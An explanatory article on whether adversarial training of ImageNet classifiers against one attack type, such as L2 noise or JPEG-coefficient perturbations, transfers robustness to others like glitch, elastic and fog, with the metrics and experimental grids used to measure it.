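# Transfer of Robustness Between Types of Image Attack: JPEG, Glitch and Other Non-Lp Perturbations

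## The question and the attacks it concerns

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that labels what a picture shows. Developers train it on labelled photographs, and the best-known collection of these is ImageNet, whose standard version covers 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to kitchen tools. A good classifier labels most new photographs of the same sort correctly, but it can be wrong nearly every time on photographs that somebody has altered to fool it, even when the alteration is too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered photographs adversarial examples.

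*JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, a 2017 workshop paper by Shin and Song, gives a typical case. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used in this research, correctly labelled 70.7% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Shin and Song then allowed each colour value to change by about 1/255 of its range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, and searched for the most harmful combination of changes. Accuracy fell to 1.6%.

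The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and trains it to label the attacked images correctly. This helps against the attack used in training, but attackers can use another. Online advertisers already evade ad blockers in a similar way, changing the pixels of their ads until a blocker trained on last year's ads lets them through. So it matters whether hardening a classifier against one attack type also hardens it against others, an effect called robustness transfer. An attack type is a family of allowed distortions, together with a procedure that searches the family for an image the model gets wrong. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) set out to measure when robustness transfers and how much.

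### Pixel limits, the search, and adversarial training

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, running from 0 to 255. Most work on adversarial examples limits the attacker by the size of the change to that list. If x is the original and x′ the attacked image, the rule is

‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

where ε is the distortion size and p selects a way of measuring. Under L∞ the size is the largest change to any single number. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and L1 is the plain sum of the changes, ignoring sign. A change inside such a limit is an Lp perturbation.

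The choice of norm greatly affects which changes an attacker can make. If an attacker changes every number in the picture by 4, the change has an L∞ size of 4, an L2 size of about 1,552 and an L1 size of 602,112. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1,552 could instead change just 37 of the numbers, each from 0 to 255, which an L∞ limit of 4 forbids. An L1 budget of 602,112 would allow the same change to 2,361 numbers.

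Finding the worst image inside the limit by trial and error is hopeless with 150,528 numbers to set. The usual method is projected gradient descent, and it needs access to the network's internals:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change that respects the limit.
2. Compute the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the right one, and its gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction that raises the loss fastest.
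3. Move all the values a small step in that direction.
4. If the total change now breaks the limit, project it back to the nearest permitted change. For L∞ this means clipping each change to between −ε and ε; for L2 it means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, typically between ten and a few hundred times.

In the targeted variant, the attacker picks a particular wrong label and pushes the network towards it, which is harder than causing an error of any kind. Kang and colleagues used this variant, drawing the wrong label at random for each image.

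Adversarial training puts that search inside the training loop. In symbols, ordinary training picks the network's weights to minimise the loss on the training images; adversarial training picks them to minimise the sum, over images, of

max L(f(x + r), y), with r ranging over the permitted changes

where f is the network, y the right label and L the loss. In the recipe that Kang and colleagues took over from Aleksander Madry and colleagues (2017), the developer draws a batch of images and a random wrong label for each, attacks the network in its current state at a distortion size drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and then updates the weights on the attacked images alone. Ten search steps per image are enough for most attack types, though the training run then costs many times what ordinary training does.

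L∞ adversarial training makes a model much more accurate on attacked images but much less accurate on unmodified ones. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; rewritten by a larger team in 2023) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.1% of unmodified ImageNet images and 0.0% of images that an L∞ attacker has changed by up to 4/255. After L∞ adversarial training at 8/255, it correctly classifies 38.9% of the attacked images and 54.5% of the unmodified ones.

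### Two things that robustness transfer is not

"Transfer" has an older meaning in this field. Adversarial images made for one network often mislead a second network that the attacker never examined, and researchers call this a transfer attack. Robustness transfer instead concerns a single model facing several types of attack. In a proper test, the attacker makes new images against that model for each type.

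Adversarial images optimised against one model can be much weaker against another. Kaufmann and colleagues optimised images against a ResNet-50, using eight types of attack that are not defined by a simple limit on pixel changes. On 1,000 test pictures, the ResNet-50 averaged 13.2% correct. A newer network, ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, scored 67.7% on the same images, 74.7% when the same distortions were applied at random settings, and 82.1% on untouched pictures. The optimised images therefore lowered its score by about seven points more than random distortion did, but harmed it far less than they harmed the ResNet-50. A model can therefore do well on images optimised against another model and still have little or no robustness to attacks optimised against itself.

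The other source of confusion is JPEG, the common file format that shrinks photographs by discarding detail people hardly notice. Several groups had proposed a defence that compresses and decompresses each incoming picture before classifying it, in the hope that the attacker's faint changes would vanish with the discarded detail. At first this seemed to work. In Shin and Song's tests, a ten-step attack cut accuracy to 1.6% without the defence, but only to 52.0% when pictures were compressed at quality 25 (on a scale of 0 to 100). The defence also lowered accuracy on untouched pictures from 70.7% to 60.2%.

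But the attacker in that test took no account of the compression. JPEG rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search through it fails. Shin and Song replaced round(x) with round(x) + (x − round(x))³, which has a usable slope and never differs from true rounding by more than 0.125. Attacking through this smoothed JPEG reduced accuracy under the quality-25 defence to 12.9%. The resulting images were surprisingly specialised, since a network without JPEG still classified 62.2% of them correctly. A combined search over no compression and three quality levels, with a limit of 3/255, produced images that reduced accuracy to between 1.0% and 10.6% in all four settings.

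That story concerns JPEG as a filter in front of a network. Research on robustness transfer instead uses JPEG as a space in which the attacker perturbs the image, and "robust to JPEG" there means that the network still classifies images correctly after such an attack. A result about one use of JPEG is little evidence about the other.

### The JPEG attack

Kang and colleagues introduced the JPEG attack in 2019, using Shin and Song's method of making compression differentiable. The attack follows the stages of the file format.

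First comes a change of colour coordinates. JPEG replaces red, green and blue with one brightness channel and two channels that carry only colour, and it halves the resolution of the colour channels in each direction, because people see finer detail in brightness than in colour. Next it cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform to each block. This turns 64 values into 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone to a very fine checkerboard. For a block B, the coefficient for the pattern with u waves in one direction and v in the other is

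C(u, v) = ¼ α(u) α(v) × the sum over all x and y of B(x, y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

with x and y running from 0 to 7, α(0) = 1/√2 and α = 1 otherwise.

Here the attacker steps in. Instead of changing pixels he changes coefficients, and the limit applies to them:

‖JPEG(x) − JPEG(x′)‖∞ ≤ ε

Each coefficient can change by at most ε, and projected gradient descent searches for the changes that most mislead the classifier. The attack then rounds the coefficients, as a JPEG encoder would, and reverses the earlier conversion steps to produce an ordinary image.

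Unlike a change to one pixel, a change to one coefficient affects a whole block. By the formula above, raising the flat-tone coefficient by 8 brightens all 64 values of the block by 1, while raising another coefficient adds a faint ripple across the block. Large changes make the image resemble a badly compressed photograph, with visible blocks and ripples. The transform from pixels to coefficients is linear apart from the rounding, so a bounded change to the coefficients is also a bounded change to the pixels, although the set of allowed changes has a different shape. Of the non-Lp attacks, JPEG is mathematically the closest to Lp noise.

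### The glitch attack and the others

Kaufmann and colleagues built their attacks, including glitch, on the same general plan. A fixed, differentiable function A takes the original image and a set of adjustable parameters δ, and returns the distorted image, x′ = A(x, δ). The attacker runs projected gradient descent on δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. These non-Lp attacks therefore still have an Lp limit, but it applies to the distortion's parameters rather than directly to the pixel changes.

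Glitch imitates the coloured fuzz of a corrupted video signal. It greys out the picture, divides it into horizontal bars, and slides the red, green and blue channels independently within each bar, which leaves coloured fringes along the edges of objects. The controls, each at most ε, set the distortion within the bars. This is a different kind of operation from JPEG. Where a dark object meets a bright background, a small slide can change a colour value by a large part of its range, so a glitch image may lie far outside any Lp limit that researchers normally train against. Pixels in the same bar also move together, so an attacker can't use Glitch to add an arbitrary faint pattern to the picture.

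Seven other attacks recur in the experiments. Elastic warps the image by giving each pixel the colour of a nearby point, following a smoothed field of arrows that the attacker tunes. Wood overlays rings like wood grain, made from concentric sine waves whose inputs the attacker tunes. Kaleidoscope covers parts of the image with randomly coloured polygons, and the attacker adjusts their fill colour and the lightness of their borders. Pixel divides the image into square blocks, and the attacker chooses how coarse each one looks. Snow scatters flakes over the image, and the attacker sets the brightness of each flake. Gabor covers the image with Gabor noise, a texture of small striped patches, and the attacker optimises the sparse grid of points from which the patches grow. Fog is generated by the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way of drawing random clouds and terrain, and the attacker tunes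 its parameters.

The set of attacks changed between versions of the benchmark. In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) scored models on L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks. The 2023 version has nineteen non-Lp attacks, with a core set of eight: JPEG, elastic, wood, glitch, kaleidoscope, pixel, snow and Gabor. Fog is now one of the eleven supplementary attacks. Glitch has no counterpart in the 2019 experiments.

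### Whether people can still label the images

An attack exposes a classifier's mistake only if the original label still fits the distorted image, for example if a dog is still recognizable as a dog. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore paid people to label images attacked at the benchmark's medium strength. Raters chose from a list of classes or marked the image as too corrupted. Four raters judged each image, and the majority decided.

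| Images | Labelled correctly (%) | Marked corrupted or ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 95.4 | 4.2 |
| JPEG | 93.4 | 0.6 |
| Gabor | 93.4 | 4.0 |
| Kaleidoscope | 93.0 | 6.2 |
| Pixel | 92.6 | 1.8 |
| Elastic | 92.0 | 2.0 |
| Wood | 91.4 | 1.8 |
| Snow | 90.0 | 3.2 |
| Glitch | 80.2 | 16.0 |

Differences of a few points here probably mean little. Raters marked fewer JPEG images as corrupted than untouched photographs, which is unlikely to reflect the quality of the pictures. Glitch had a larger effect, lowering the raters' accuracy by 15 points, compared with 2 for JPEG, and they marked about one glitch image in six as corrupted.

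People also misclassify some glitch images, so the best score to expect from a model against glitch is nearer 80% than 95%. This explains only part of the models' failure, since none of the ten models in the main results of the 2023 paper got more than 23.8% of glitch images right. When JPEG and glitch results disagree, one possible reason is that some glitch images are hard to recognize, and this needs ruling out before considering deeper explanations.

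### Robust, average and union accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under a given attack at a given distortion size. It depends on how well the attacker searches for distortions that cause errors. The ViT-large version of DINOv2, a large image network trained mostly without labels, scored 15.3% against projected gradient descent with an L∞ limit of 4/255, but 0.0% against a stronger collection of L∞ searches. The same stronger searches lowered the score of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Any published robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and the gap can be wide for models without adversarial training.

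With several attack types there are several robust accuracies, and two ways to combine them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both in terms of error. Write R(f; S) for the share of images on which an attacker can make the model f err using a change from the set S. For attack sets S₁ to Sₙ,

average error = (1/n) × [R(f; S₁) + … + R(f; Sₙ)]

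worst-case error = R(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

Average accuracy and union accuracy are 100% minus the corresponding error rates. Union accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the set. Tramèr and Boneh consider it the more natural measure for security, since a real attacker picks whichever attack works on a given image.

The invented example below has five images and five attacks. Each attack succeeds on exactly one image.

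| | JPEG | Glitch | Elastic | Snow | Fog | Right under all five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | wrong | right | right | right | right | no |
| Image 2 | right | wrong | right | right | right | no |
| Image 3 | right | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| Image 4 | right | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| Image 5 | right | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

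Average accuracy is 80% and union accuracy is zero. If all five attacks instead succeed on image 1 and fail on the rest, every column and the average are still 80%, but union accuracy is now 80% too. The two models therefore have the same robustness profile, which is the list of separate robust accuracies, despite their different union accuracies. The profile only sets an upper limit on union accuracy, which can never exceed the lowest figure in the list.

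In practice, that ceiling is often the main limit. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained a network against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and tested it against twelve attack types. Average accuracy was 44.25%, but union accuracy was 0.10%. Most of that drop came from a warping attack called StAdv, under which the network classified only 0.79% of images correctly.

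*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar et al., 2023) compared 16 defended models under nine attack types at 20 strengths each. It found respectable progress in average robustness, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack. This worst-case score uses the one attack that does the most damage to a model overall, so it is more lenient than union accuracy, which lets the attacker pick a different attack for each image.

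### Why distortion sizes need calibrating

An ε of 8 means something different for every attack. For L∞ in the 2019 experiments, each colour value can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. For elastic, each arrow in the warping field can reach up to 8 pixels sideways and 8 up or down before smoothing. For snow, 8 is the top of the range. For L1, it would be an undetectable change, since the smallest L1 size used was 9,562.5. Because the units differ, it is not meaningful to compare how well a model copes with JPEG at 1 and elastic at 1.

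Rescaling the units would not fix this, because attacks also grow stronger at different rates as their size increases. An attack's strength can be measured by the best accuracy that adversarial training achieves against it. Doubling the L∞ size from 16 to 32 cuts that accuracy from 40.1% to 12.9%, while quadrupling the fog size from 2,048 to 8,192 cuts it only from 68.4% to 64.7%.

A poorly chosen range of attack sizes can reverse a conclusion. Kang and colleagues tested a model with heavy L2 adversarial training against elastic attacks. The model looked well defended at small elastic sizes, and testing only those would have suggested that robustness transferred, but the protection was gone at large sizes. They therefore chose the ends of each range by the attack's effect. Under the smallest attack, an adversarially trained model should be about as accurate as an ordinary model is on unaltered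 images (within 3 points of 87%, on the 100-class subset of ImageNet they used). The largest attack should push accuracy below 25% or produce images that confuse people.

### UAR and UA2

Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR, builds this calibration into a score. Its normaliser is the Adversarial Training Accuracy, ATA(A, ε): the best accuracy that any adversarially trained model reaches under attack A at size ε, when the developer trains against A itself and may choose the training size freely. For a model M and six sizes ε₁ to ε₆,

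UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

A UAR of 50 means that the model's accuracy, summed over the six sizes, is half of what direct training against the attack achieves. To choose the sizes, Kang and colleagues computed ATA at sizes that double at each step, then kept the six whose ATA values came closest to those of the L∞ attack at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

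Kang, Sun and colleagues published the ATA values with their code, so anyone can compute a UAR without adversarial training. The table gives these values for JPEG on the 100-class ImageNet subset, with invented accuracies for a model under test.

| JPEG distortion size | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (%) | 85.0 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.8 | 34.8 | 1.1 | 356.2 |
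| Invented model (%) | 80 | 74 | 60 | 35 | 6 | 0 | 255 |

The UAR is 100 × 255 / 356.2, or 71.6. If the model had the same six accuracies against fog, whose ATA values sum to 449.6, the UAR would be 56.7. The lower score is fair because the same accuracies are less impressive against fog, where direct training does much better than it does against JPEG.

We can also use the formula to calculate the sum of a model's accuracies from its UAR. Kang and colleagues report a JPEG UAR of 1.8 for an ordinary ResNet-50, so its six accuracies must add up to about 6.4 points. Even under the weakest JPEG attack, it therefore classified no more than one picture in fifteen correctly.

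A model trained against an attack does not score a UAR of 100 against it, because ATA takes the best model at each of the six sizes separately, while UAR scores a single model across all six. The highest L∞ score among the L∞-trained models was 89.1. The largest JPEG size barely affects the score, since it contributes 1.1 of the 356.2 points in the denominator. UAR also depends on how well the models used to calculate ATA were trained. In their earlier transfer study, Kang and colleagues were not confident that even 30 search steps fully solved the elastic attack during training. If stronger training could raise ATA, every UAR against that attack would drop.

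The 2023 benchmark uses a simpler score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2:

UA2 = (1/8) × the sum over the eight core attacks of Acc(A, ε_A, f)

Here f is the model and ε_A is one fixed size for each attack, normally the medium setting; Kaufmann and colleagues also define low and high settings. The formula doesn't use ATA, so it averages the accuracies without adjusting for how hard each attack is. DINOv2 ViT-large, the best model in their main results, scored 14.3% on JPEG, 42.6% on elastic, 39.7% on wood, 17.7% on glitch, 46.2% on kaleidoscope, 17.2% on pixel, 14.2% on snow and 29.9% on Gabor, which gives a UA2 of 27.7%.

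UA2 is an average accuracy, so it has the weakness shown in the invented table of five images. ConvNeXt-V2-large, an ordinary network without adversarial training, has a UA2 of 19.2%, nearly double the 10.0% of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. But its accuracy under JPEG alone is 0.0%, so its union accuracy over the eight attacks is also 0.0%.

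## Experiments that train against one attack and test against others

The most direct way to measure robustness transfer is to train a model against each attack type and then test every model against every type. Earlier experiments, including Tramèr and Boneh's, used small images and a single distortion size for each attack. In May 2019 Kang and colleagues used full-size photographs and a range of distortion sizes for each attack. With a poorly chosen range, the same models would have led to false conclusions about which attacks are strong and which kinds of robustness transfer.

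### A grid of 32 models and 32 attacks

Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on every tenth ImageNet class, 100 classes in all, so random guessing would be right 1% of the time. For each of five attack types, they chose six or seven distortion sizes, each double the last, and trained one network per size.

| Attack type | Smallest size | Largest size | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 1 | 32 | 6 |
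| L2 | 150 | 4,800 | 6 |
| L1 | 9,562.5 | 612,000 | 7 |
| JPEG | 0.03125 | 1 | 6 |
| Elastic | 0.25 | 16 | 7 |

They then ran all 32 attacks against each of the 32 networks, for a total of 1,024 accuracies. In 206 of these, the attack is the same type the network trained against, and the other 818 measure transfer to a different type.

The training runs differed only in the attack, and each made 90 passes through the photographs on the same schedule. The attack took ten search steps per image in training and 50 in testing, because an unfinished search at test time would make a network look more robust than it is. The Elastic attack is harder to optimise, so it took 30 in training and 100 in testing. Each step had length ε/√n, where n is the number of steps. With ten steps, that is about 0.32ε, so the search could travel 3.2ε in total, more than the 2ε width of a colour value's permitted range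 under L∞.

Kang and colleagues used the Frank–Wolfe algorithm for the L1 attack instead of projected gradient descent. Projected gradient descent has to return to the nearest permitted image after each step, which is complicated for L1 because the total change must stay within the budget and every colour value must stay between 0 and 255. Frank–Wolfe avoids this projection. At each step it moves colour values to 0 or 255, starting with those that have the largest gradients, until the budget runs out, then averages the result with the previous image. The smallest L1 budget is enough to move about 37 of the 150,528 colour values across the full range, and the largest is enough to move 2,400. L1 training therefore trains a network to handle large changes to a small part of the picture, rather than the tiny changes everywhere that L∞ training uses.

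Kang and colleagues considered full-size images necessary for the JPEG and elastic attacks. For JPEG, the reason is that it works on blocks of 8 by 8 values. A 224-by-224 image has 784 such blocks in its brightness channel, while a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image has only 16, so one block of the smaller image can cover most of an animal's head.

### How a badly chosen range misleads

To show how testing too few attack sizes can mislead, Kang and colleagues removed the smaller sizes of L1, elastic and JPEG and the larger sizes of L∞ and L2 from their own grid. On the reduced grid, L1 seemed stronger than L∞, L2 and JPEG, and training against the other four attacks seemed to give almost no robustness against elastic. Neither impression holds on the full grid.

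In August 2019, Kang and colleagues released calibration figures with the code for the first version of their unforeseen-attack benchmark. The figures give the best accuracy that direct adversarial training achieves at each attack size, and anyone can use them to reproduce the illusion that L1 is more damaging than L∞. At the three largest L1 sizes, the accuracies are 68.9%, 56.4% and 36.1%, an average of 53.8%. At the three smallest L∞ sizes, they are 84.6%, 82.1% and 76.2%, an average of 81.0%, which makes L1 look far more damaging. Over all six calibrated sizes, however, the averages are 67.5% for L1 and 60.5% for L∞, so L∞ is the harder attack to train against.

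Networks trained against other attacks do resist weak elastic distortions, so testing only strong ones leads to a false failure, in which this resistance goes unnoticed. Testing only weak distortions leads to the opposite error, false transfer. The table below illustrates both errors with an invented network that behaves roughly as the heavily L2-trained network did against elastic attacks.

| Elastic size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
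|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy from direct training (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Invented L2-trained network (%) | 84 | 80 | 60 | 25 | 4 | 0 |

At the two smallest sizes, the invented network achieves 97% of what direct training achieves, which looks like nearly perfect transfer. At the three largest, it achieves 19%, which looks like almost none. Over all six sizes, it achieves 63%. All three figures are correct, but only the last comes from a range chosen without favouring a particular result.

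It is also easy to pick the wrong range of attack sizes by looking at the images, because an attacker with a large budget uses most of it only when the network is hard to fool. In the August 2019 announcement of their benchmark, Kang and colleagues show the same strong attack on a photograph of an espresso maker against an undefended, a weakly defended and a strongly defended network. The distortion becomes more visible as the defence improves. A researcher who judged the attack by images made against an undefended network would think it subtle, and might allow a budget that ruins the picture when a better network forces the attacker to use it. Kang and colleagues therefore advise choosing sizes by attacking adversarially trained models.

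### Conclusions that do not depend on the units

Even over a well-chosen range of sizes, attacks are hard to compare because they strengthen at different rates as their sizes double. If a network does better against elastic at 4 than against L∞ at 8, it may be more robust to elastic attacks, or the elastic attack may be weaker at that size. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that would hold however the sizes were relabelled, and they found two.

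Networks trained against elastic attacks were more accurate under those attacks than under the others. That result alone could be an artefact, since the chosen elastic attack sizes might just be gentler. But raising the elastic training size to 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of size 4 and above, and lowered accuracy against every other attack. This comparison tests two networks on the same attack at the same size, such as JPEG at 0.5, so it doesn't require converting between units. The harm appears only as the training size grows, so a test at a single training size could not have revealed it.

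Kang and colleagues compared training under the two standard pixel limits, pairing L2 training at 300, 600, 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 with L∞ training at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, respectively. In each pair, the L2-trained network was slightly less accurate against L∞ attacks and more accurate against all the others. The pairs cover every size at which L∞ training helps, so the advantage of L2 does not depend on how one matches the two scales.

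They also made a comparison that favoured L∞ training by choosing, for each attack in the stronger half of the set, the L∞-trained network that did best against it. A single L2-trained network, the one at 4,800, still matched or beat these choices. They called L2 training "weakly better", which seems fair because it does slightly worse against L∞ itself.

Geometry may explain why L2 training helps against L∞ attacks. Changing all 150,528 numbers in an image by 0.77 gives a change with an L2 size of about 300. An L2 limit of 300 therefore permits every change that an L∞ limit of 0.77 permits, as well as large changes to a few numbers, which L∞ training never produces. At the top of the range, an L2 limit of 4,800 permits every L∞ change up to about 12.4. The calibration figures are consistent with this, since the best directly trained network reaches 19.9% against L2 at 4,800 but 40.1% against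 L∞ at 16. L2 training thus covers a slightly weaker L∞ attack along with many other changes. This does not explain why L2 training should help against warping, which can change pixels by more than any small limit allows.

### The follow-up with eight attacks

The first version of the unforeseen-attack benchmark, in August 2019, extended the grid. It kept ResNet-50 and the same 100 classes, and added fog, snow and Gabor attacks. Kang and colleagues adversarially trained one network at each of six calibrated sizes for each of the eight attack types, 48 networks in total. They scored each network by UAR instead of reporting separate accuracies. The main summary is the mean UAR over the six attacks used in neither L∞ nor L2 training: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor.

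| Training attack and size | Accuracy on untouched images (%) | UAR, L∞ | UAR, L2 | Mean UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

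A network without adversarial training had a mean UAR of 14.0, so both kinds of training helped a great deal against attacks they did not include. But they behaved differently as the training size grew. Up to an L∞ size of 4, the L∞ score and the mean UAR rose together. Increasing the L∞ size from 8 to 32 raised the L∞ score from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the mean UAR from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who tested only against L∞ would therefore have chosen a network trained at 16 or 32, which gave worse protection against the other attacks on average. The score against L2, the attack most similar to L∞, also fell, by 30 points.

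Lower general accuracy explains only a small part of this decline. Heavy adversarial training makes a network less accurate on untouched images, and a network that mislabels more of those will usually mislabel more attacked images too. But when the L∞ training size rose from 8 to 32, accuracy on untouched images fell by 11% in relative terms, while mean UAR fell by 25% and the L2 score by 42%. In L2 training, raising the size from 2,400 to 4,800 lowered accuracy on untouched images by 8.5 points but mean UAR by only 0.2 points. More likely, heavy L∞ training fits the network closely to L∞ distortions and makes it less robust to other kinds.

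In their announcement, Kang and colleagues plot the same effect for a single pair of attacks. As the perturbation size used in L∞ training increases, accuracy at first rises against both L∞ and L1 attacks. Accuracy against the L∞ attack then stays about the same, peaking at a training size of 8, while accuracy against the L1 attack declines. They say the peak occurs because a size of 8 is enough to defend against the L∞ attack in the plot, and training at larger sizes only lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

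Some of the other trained networks have learned their own training attacks equally well, so comparing them shows how much the choice of attack matters. The table covers three sizes for each of three training attacks.

| Training attack and size | UAR against the training attack | UAR against L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 600 | 71.6 | 61.9 |
| L2, 1,200 | 82.0 | 72.9 |
| L2, 2,400 | 88.5 | 79.6 |
| L1, 76,500 | 70 | 50 |
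| L1, 153,000 | 81 | 54 |
| L1, 306,000 | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic, 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic, 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, 8 | 91 | 31 |

Three of these networks score 81 or 82 against the attack they were trained on. Against L∞ attacks, the L2-trained network scores 72.9, the L1-trained network 54 and the elastic-trained network 36. Over the range tested, heavier L2 or L1 training raises the L∞ score, while heavier elastic training lowers it. Heavier L∞ training eventually lowers the L1 score, so transfer between L1 and L∞ depends on which attack is used in training.

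A ResNet-50 without adversarial training scores 2.7 against L∞, while one trained against elastic attacks of size 8 still scores 31. Raising the elastic training size from 2 to 8 lowers average accuracy over the six L∞ sizes by about 4 points and raises it over the six elastic sizes by about 15. Heavy elastic training therefore loses only a little of the L∞ robustness gained from lighter elastic training, which is a milder effect than the phrase "hurts robustness to other attacks" suggests, at least where L∞ is the other attack.

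L2 training substantially improved robustness to L1 and JPEG, and also to elastic, Gabor and snow, which have little in common with L2 noise. Of the six other attacks, it clearly failed only on fog. Networks trained directly against fog keep at least 64.7% accuracy at every calibrated size, so fog can be learned, but L2 training did not transfer to it. One possible reason is that fog changes large areas smoothly and by a lot, while an L2 attacker usually produces faint, finely structured noise.

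An average UAR of 50.7 is only about half of what direct training would give. For every attack in the study, the best adversarially trained network scored above 80, and often above 90. Training against L∞ and L2 together raised the mean only to 50.9 and took twice the computation.

Kang and colleagues also concluded from the follow-up that testing against the various Lp attacks gives very similar information, and that researchers should test against less similar attacks instead. The table supports the first conclusion for L2-trained networks, whose L∞ and L2 scores rise and level off together, but not for heavily L∞-trained networks, which score 88.1 on L∞ and 41.9 on L2 at a training size of 32. Adding an L2 test would have shown the developer that something had gone wrong, even without fog, snow or warping.

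### JPEG in the two grids

Ordinary networks do worst against the JPEG attack. In the follow-up, every network without adversarial training scored 1.8 or 1.9 on JPEG, even one trained on about a billion images. Any sizeable JPEG score in the grid therefore comes from adversarial training.

Several kinds of training improve robustness to JPEG attacks. In the May 2019 grid, L2 training gave higher accuracy under JPEG attacks than L∞ training at every pair of perturbation sizes. Elastic training at size 4 or more gave lower accuracy under these attacks than lighter elastic training. In the follow-up, a network trained against L2 attacks was again substantially more robust to JPEG attacks than an undefended one.

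The clearest result for networks trained against JPEG is that they defended well against weak elastic attacks, as did networks trained against the three Lp attacks. The truncated grid did not show this because it left out the small elastic sizes. JPEG training thus gives some protection against a distortion that moves pixels, even though the JPEG attack changes only their colour.

A high JPEG UAR is good evidence of robustness to small and moderate JPEG distortions but little evidence of robustness to large ones. The best accuracy from direct training falls gradually up to size 0.5 and then drops sharply, so the four smallest sizes account for 90% of the denominator of the JPEG UAR. A network could match direct training at those four sizes, get every image wrong at the two largest, and still score 90. For fog, the two largest sizes supply 29% of the denominator, so the same failure would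 lower a network's score far more.

Kang and colleagues also released L2 and L1 versions of their JPEG attack. The standard version lets every JPEG coefficient change by up to ε, while these versions limit the total size of the change, so the attacker can make large changes to a few coefficients and leave the rest alone. Because JPEG halves the resolution of the colour channels, a 224-by-224 picture has 75,264 coefficients, half as many as it has colour values. Changing each of them by 0.93 reaches an L2 limit of 256.

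| Attack in JPEG space | Largest calibrated size | Best accuracy from direct training at that size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each coefficient (L∞) | 2 | 1.1 |
| L2 limit | 256 | 3.4 |
| L1 limit | 131,072 | 41.8 |

The L2 version of the JPEG attack at 256 includes every change that the standard L∞ version allows up to 0.93. Direct training achieves only 3.4% against it, compared with 34.8% against the standard version at 1. L2 and L∞ are related in the same way in pixel space, and in both cases the L2 limit gives the attacker useful extra options. In their announcement, Kang and colleagues suggested starting tests of a new defence with the L2 JPEG attack, L1, elastic and fog. Results for "JPEG robustness" can therefore refer to different attacks, and a score against one version cannot be assumed to hold for another.

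### Cause and effect, and how far the results extend

Within each grid, the researchers varied the training attack but kept the architecture, photographs and training schedule the same. So if one network resists elastic attacks better than another, the training attack is the cause, apart from chance differences between runs. Those differences seem small, because the results changed only slightly when the follow-up repeated part of the grid with new random seeds. They also changed only slightly in a second set of attacks that used 50 search steps instead of 200. Comparing published models could not support the same inference, because such models usually differ in size, data and training method all at once.

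The causal claim covers one training recipe, however. Every network in the main grids is a ResNet-50. The August 2019 study also trained ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10 at the same L∞ sizes, 1 to 32, but left out the heaviest L1 and L2 training because training ran into difficulty at those sizes. Later architectures, larger data sets and training methods that mix ordinary and attacked images could change the amount of transfer. The recipe did differ between the two ImageNet studies in weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, which was 20 times larger in the follow-up. L2 training had an advantage over L∞ training in both studies, which is mild evidence that the advantage does not depend on this setting. The difference in weight decay also means that accuracies from the two grids are not directly comparable.

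The choice of attacks also limits these results. Both studies used targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out than attacks that accept any wrong label. The search method was also the same throughout. Stronger attacks would lower many of the scores, perhaps by different amounts for different attack types. The elastic scores are the most doubtful, because Kang and colleagues were unsure that their search had found the strongest elastic distortions during training. If the test search also fell short, every elastic score in the grids is too high, including those that seem to show transfer from L2 or JPEG training.

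Kang and colleagues published their trained networks along with the attacks, so other researchers can check some of these results directly. They can run a new attack against the 2019 networks without repeating the training, which took the most computation.

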